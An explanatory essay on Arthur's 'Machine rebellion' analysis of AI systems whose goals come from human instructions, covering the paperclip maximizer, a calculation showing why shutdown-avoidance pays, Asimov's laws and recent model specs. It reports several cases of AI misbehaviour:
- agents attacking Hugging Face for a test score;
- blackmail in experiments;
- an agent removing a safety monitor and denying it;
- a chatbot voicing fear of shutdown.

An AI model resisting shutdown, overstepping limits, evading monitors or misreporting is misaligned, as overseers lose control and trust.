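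## Mining robots, paperclips, Asimov's laws and Elysium: revolts that begin with human instructions

The machine that hesitates to attack wants to survive, and people share that motive, so they can guess what it might do. In *Machine rebellion*, Arthur also considers machines that want only what their makers told them to want. They need no grievance to revolt, and some are not very clever. Arthur thinks they could behave far more strangely than Skynet.

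### Robots that want better ore

Arthur imagines mining robots whose main motivation is to find and extract a particular ore. They might demand that their owners move them to a better site, defect to a company with richer deposits, or get tired of titanium and want to mine aluminium. Or they might notice that humans value gold more, decide they should be allowed to mine it, and kill the gold-mining machines and any human who tries to stop them.

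These cases have different causes. A robot that exists to extract as much titanium as possible has a good reason to demand a better site, or to defect to a company with richer deposits. But it would not get tired of titanium by default, because boredom evolved in animals and the robot was built for one task. The robots that want gold must care about more than one ore, since otherwise gold's price would not matter to them. Their makers have somehow given them an interest in what humans value, but the robots have misunderstood it.

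The robots that demand a better site and the ones that defect are both still pursuing their original goal. Their makers wanted titanium for the company but left out "for the company" because it seemed too obvious to mention, so the defectors can leave without abandoning that goal.

Arthur thinks such behaviour would be hard to foresee because evolution does not limit a machine's motives. The urge to reproduce explains even behaviour that seems mad, such as a male spider dancing for a mate and then getting eaten. Aliens presumably evolved too, so the motives of an AI made by humans could be stranger to us than theirs. For example, it might hold a valuable invention hostage until people built it a tongue with taste buds and brought it a dessert cart.

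He calls motives like these "perpendicular" to ours, meaning that they are unrelated to human interests rather than opposed to them. Machines' motives can also be perpendicular to one another, so machines might fight among themselves. Arthur's example is a war between a paperclip maximizer and something like the Greenfly, machines in Alastair Reynolds's novels that turn everything into habitats for life.

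### The paperclip maximizer

Arthur's paperclip maximizer starts out in a factory, able to learn better ways of doing its job, and eventually turns the whole galaxy into paperclips or machines for making them. It wants to live only so that it can make more. Arthur thinks it might let humans live if they agreed to make paperclips too, but only as long as their work produced more paperclips than the AI could make from their bodies and the land and energy they use.

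Science fiction has better-known machines that consume everything, such as the Borg in *Star Trek* and the Replicators in *Stargate*. Arthur distinguishes them from a paperclip maximizer because they share the goals of living things, to absorb, assimilate and reproduce. A paperclip maximizer may also fill a galaxy with copies of itself, but the copies are only equipment. Once they had used up all the other metal, it would have a reason to melt most of them down for paperclips, which the Borg would have no reason to do.

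The difference matters little to anyone in the machine's way, though it matters to whoever chooses its goal. *The Paperclip Maximizer* (Arthur and Warburton, 2019) emphasizes the similarity. The episode's description explains instrumental convergence as two entities with "wildly different ultimate goals" acting very much alike. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had suggested another example, in which an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

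A small calculation shows why the goals can differ so much. Suppose a machine makes *r* paperclips a year, and at the end of each year there is a probability *q* that its owners switch it off for good. It will run for 1/*q* years on average, so its expected output is

*r* / *q*

With a million paperclips a year and a 10% annual chance of shutdown, that comes to 10 million. If the machine halves the risk, it can expect to make 20 million. The advantage of avoiding shutdown does not depend on what *r* counts, so a machine that plants a million trees a year would also double its expected total by halving the risk.

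The calculation depends on the goal having no upper limit. A machine whose goal is exactly one million paperclips finishes in the first year and gains nothing from a second. Bostrom replies that the machine could never be quite certain it had counted correctly, and might use enormous resources checking. The calculation also ignores the downsides of resisting and any other goals the machine has, and Thorstad's objection concerns these omissions.

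The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 to get a test score are the nearest real example of a narrow goal leading to drastic action. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, points to how the agents treated their own survival. Coordinating agents looked for others about to run out of computing budget and gave them experiments that would help those still running. They told one agent to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for dying without the chance to start again.

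Suleyman calls this self-sacrifice. An agent that wanted above all to live would avoid such a job, while one that cared about the score might take it if others could use the result. But the agents had learned from human writing, which often mentions sacrifice, so the word does not show that any of them understood shutdown as a loss.

### Three ways to make an AI

Arthur lists three ways to make an AI: let it learn everything for itself, program all of it, or copy a human mind. He compares them to red, green and blue light, because most colours are mixtures and most AIs will be too. A copied mind might have some programming added, for example, and a mostly programmed machine might be able to learn a little.

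Arthur considers pure self-learning the most dangerous, because a machine that taught itself with very little programming could end up with motives nobody expected. His example, the paperclip maximizer, doesn't quite fit, because it learns its methods but its makers program its goal. The trouble comes from combining the two, because a machine that couldn't learn would keep running the factory badly, and one that could revise its goal might stop pursuing paperclips.

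Arthur expects a machine to find ethics as interesting as mathematics, and he thinks even a self-taught machine would take the lazy path and study what humans already know. Self-teaching, the method he fears most, could therefore also produce a machine that has absorbed human morality.

The language models of 2026 combine all three methods. They learn nearly everything, as in the first. They learn mostly from human writing, so they also pick up human habits of thought, as a rough copy of a person would. Developers then train them further towards the behaviour they want, which partly serves the same purpose as programming. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on a long document called a constitution, which Suleyman quotes as encouraging Claude to "embrace certain human-like qualities".

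Arthur was right that a learning machine would absorb human ethics. But he was too optimistic if he expected those ethics to govern its behavior, as Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed. Human writing is also full of blackmail, revenge and stories about rebellious machines, and a model learns from those.

Language models complicate Arthur's claim that machines will seek independence only if we give them something like biological motives. Suleyman points out that these models have no biological drive to stay alive. But they learn from the writing of people who do, and they can imitate that drive. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, published conversations with LaMDA, a chatbot he believed was sentient. When asked what it feared, LaMDA answered that being switched off "would be exactly like death for me", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

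A chatbot trained on human writing could easily produce that sentence without feeling anything. But if a similar system controlled machinery and acted as if it were afraid, its operators would have a problem whether or not the fear was real. Builders might therefore give a machine biological motives unintentionally.

### Who counts as human?

Programming has its own problems, which Arthur illustrates with Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that obey three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which puts humanity as a whole ahead of any individual.

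Robots could rebel by following these laws too eagerly. Arthur imagines them forcing people to accept their service. He notes that Asimov ended his combined *Robot* and *Foundation* series with robots steering humanity into a single hive mind for its own good. The Zeroth Law makes this easier, since neither "human" nor "humanity" has a clear definition.

In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", the robots change the definition of "human" instead. The original laws require a robot to obey and protect all humans equally. This works on an asteroid with a few technicians, but not on Earth, where billions of people may want different things. The manufacturer therefore wants robots that can tell who has legitimate authority and whom to protect first. The new robots eventually conclude that they count as human and that nobody has a better claim to authority.

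This reverses the laws without breaking them. A robot's own survival used to come last, but the first law protects a robot that counts as human. Arthur notes that the genocide the ending implies never happens, since Asimov's series continues for thousands of years afterwards.

The television series *Babylon 5* has an example of the opposite mistake. A species that has suffered many invasions builds a living weapon to kill aliens, but defines "alien" so badly that the weapon exterminates its makers too. Arthur thinks a definition of "human" based on DNA could go wrong in the same way. A machine might kill cyborgs or people with unusual mutations. It might even kill pets, since any animal poses some risk to humans. A more philosophical definition avoids this but may count robots as human, as in Asimov's story.

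The damage from a bad definition also depends on what the machine does to anything the definition leaves out. If the weapon's task had been to guard its own species, the same error would have left its makers unguarded, which they could have noticed and corrected. Because its task was to kill everything outside the definition, they had no time to learn from the mistake. People who cannot write a perfect definition can still choose a rule that does less harm when the definition is wrong.

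### Judgment instead of definitions

OpenAI has moved towards a different solution, relying more on the machine's understanding of what people mean. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

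The advantage is that a model can cope with cases its makers didn't foresee. Someone who orders a weapon to kill aliens does not want it to kill the people giving the order, and a model that understands the purpose can work that out without a definition. The mining company would not need to write "for the company" either.

The risk is that the model puts its own judgment in place of people's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, and that the result may be "paternalism or worse". Asimov's robots made this kind of decision for people when they chose a hive mind for humanity.

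OpenAI answers that the model should help people think but leave the decision to them. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it should not act on a prediction that they will change their mind as though they already had. It must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and report any disagreement openly. The Spec also keeps some limits that users cannot change, so OpenAI has not entirely replaced rules with judgment.

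Side effects are a good test of this mixture because they make a paperclip maximizer dangerous. Under one of the firm rules, models must treat their side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. However, users can now override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference because users already had considerable power to decide which side effects were acceptable. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

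Commenting on an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz doubted that telling an AI to "do what I mean" would ultimately escape the central problem of Asimov's fictional universe, although it helps and language models are good at it. Relying on judgment still requires interpreting words such as "harm", and it leaves more of the interpreting to the model. The model may do this better than a programmer writing in advance, but its mistakes are harder to find by reading the rules.

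The models also have to follow the Spec, and OpenAI admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A better definition or a better account of human intent would not have helped much against an agent that ignored both.

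### *Elysium* with the ending reversed

The earlier examples assume that the people giving the instructions mean well, at least towards their own side. Arthur drops that assumption with *Elysium*, a film in which the rich live on a space station and the poor on a ruined Earth. The hero reprograms the station's supervisory system to count everyone on Earth as a citizen, and the machines begin to serve them.

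Arthur asks viewers to imagine the reverse, in which someone with political or selfish motives narrows the definition and the system expels or exterminates the people now excluded. He adds that a computer infection could have the same effect, by accident or on purpose.

A purge carried out by people needs many helpers, some of whom may refuse, desert or warn the victims. In Arthur's version, one person with the right access is enough. An off switch might not help, because whoever changed the definition of a citizen may also control the switch. It would be more useful to require several people to approve any such change and to let the public see it.

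Those precautions would also have stopped the film's hero, who had no authority to edit the system. The happy ending depends on the same weak security as Arthur's grim one, and a tyrant could use any weakness left in place for a liberator.

People already use AI against other people in milder ways. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. These users did not have to rewrite Claude's rules, and nothing suggests that Claude was rebelling. Anthropic already prohibited such campaigns, and the update gathers the relevant rules into one section.

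Arthur also thinks machines might side with oppressed people against their rulers, perhaps because someone programmed them to value freedom and self-determination. Some fictional AIs are appalled by human cruelty, and some turn on everyone. Arthur points out that they rarely go after the oppressors themselves, for instance by blowing up their headquarters or publishing their secrets.

A targeted revolt would be better than genocide, but the machine would still have to decide who the oppressor was. Someone could lie to it, and a machine convinced that it was fighting tyranny would have a reason to resist correction. A more modest alternative is for the machine to refuse to take part. According to TechSpot, Suleyman complained that Anthropic's guidance tells Claude it may act as a conscientious objector, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A supervisory system with that option might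 refuse to carry out Arthur's purge. It might also refuse a legitimate order, but people can recover more easily from a refusal than from an attack.

### Robots that want to quit

Arthur's last difficulty is a machine that dislikes its job and wants to leave. He admits that this would be ethically awkward, because it is hard to say how using such a machine differs from slavery once "your toaster is having conversations with you". He worries that people who side with the machine may end up trying to liberate the cat, but also that those who side with the owner may start justifying forced labour by pointing out that children do chores and prisoners make licence plates. He warns that this second line of reasoning can lead to inhuman practices.

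Arthur's distinction between biological and task-based motives helps a little. A robot that wants nothing except to mine titanium isn't working against its will, so "slavery" may be the wrong word. It might still be wrong to create a being that could feel and then limit its desires to what its owner finds useful. And if the robot had learned from human writing to want freedom, people would have to decide whether it really wanted to leave or was only repeating what a person would say.

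In October 2026 Anthropic announced that from 12 November its usage policy would prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The rule is meant only for extreme cases. Suleyman argues that AI systems are not conscious, and that training them to think they may deserve protection could make them impossible to control.
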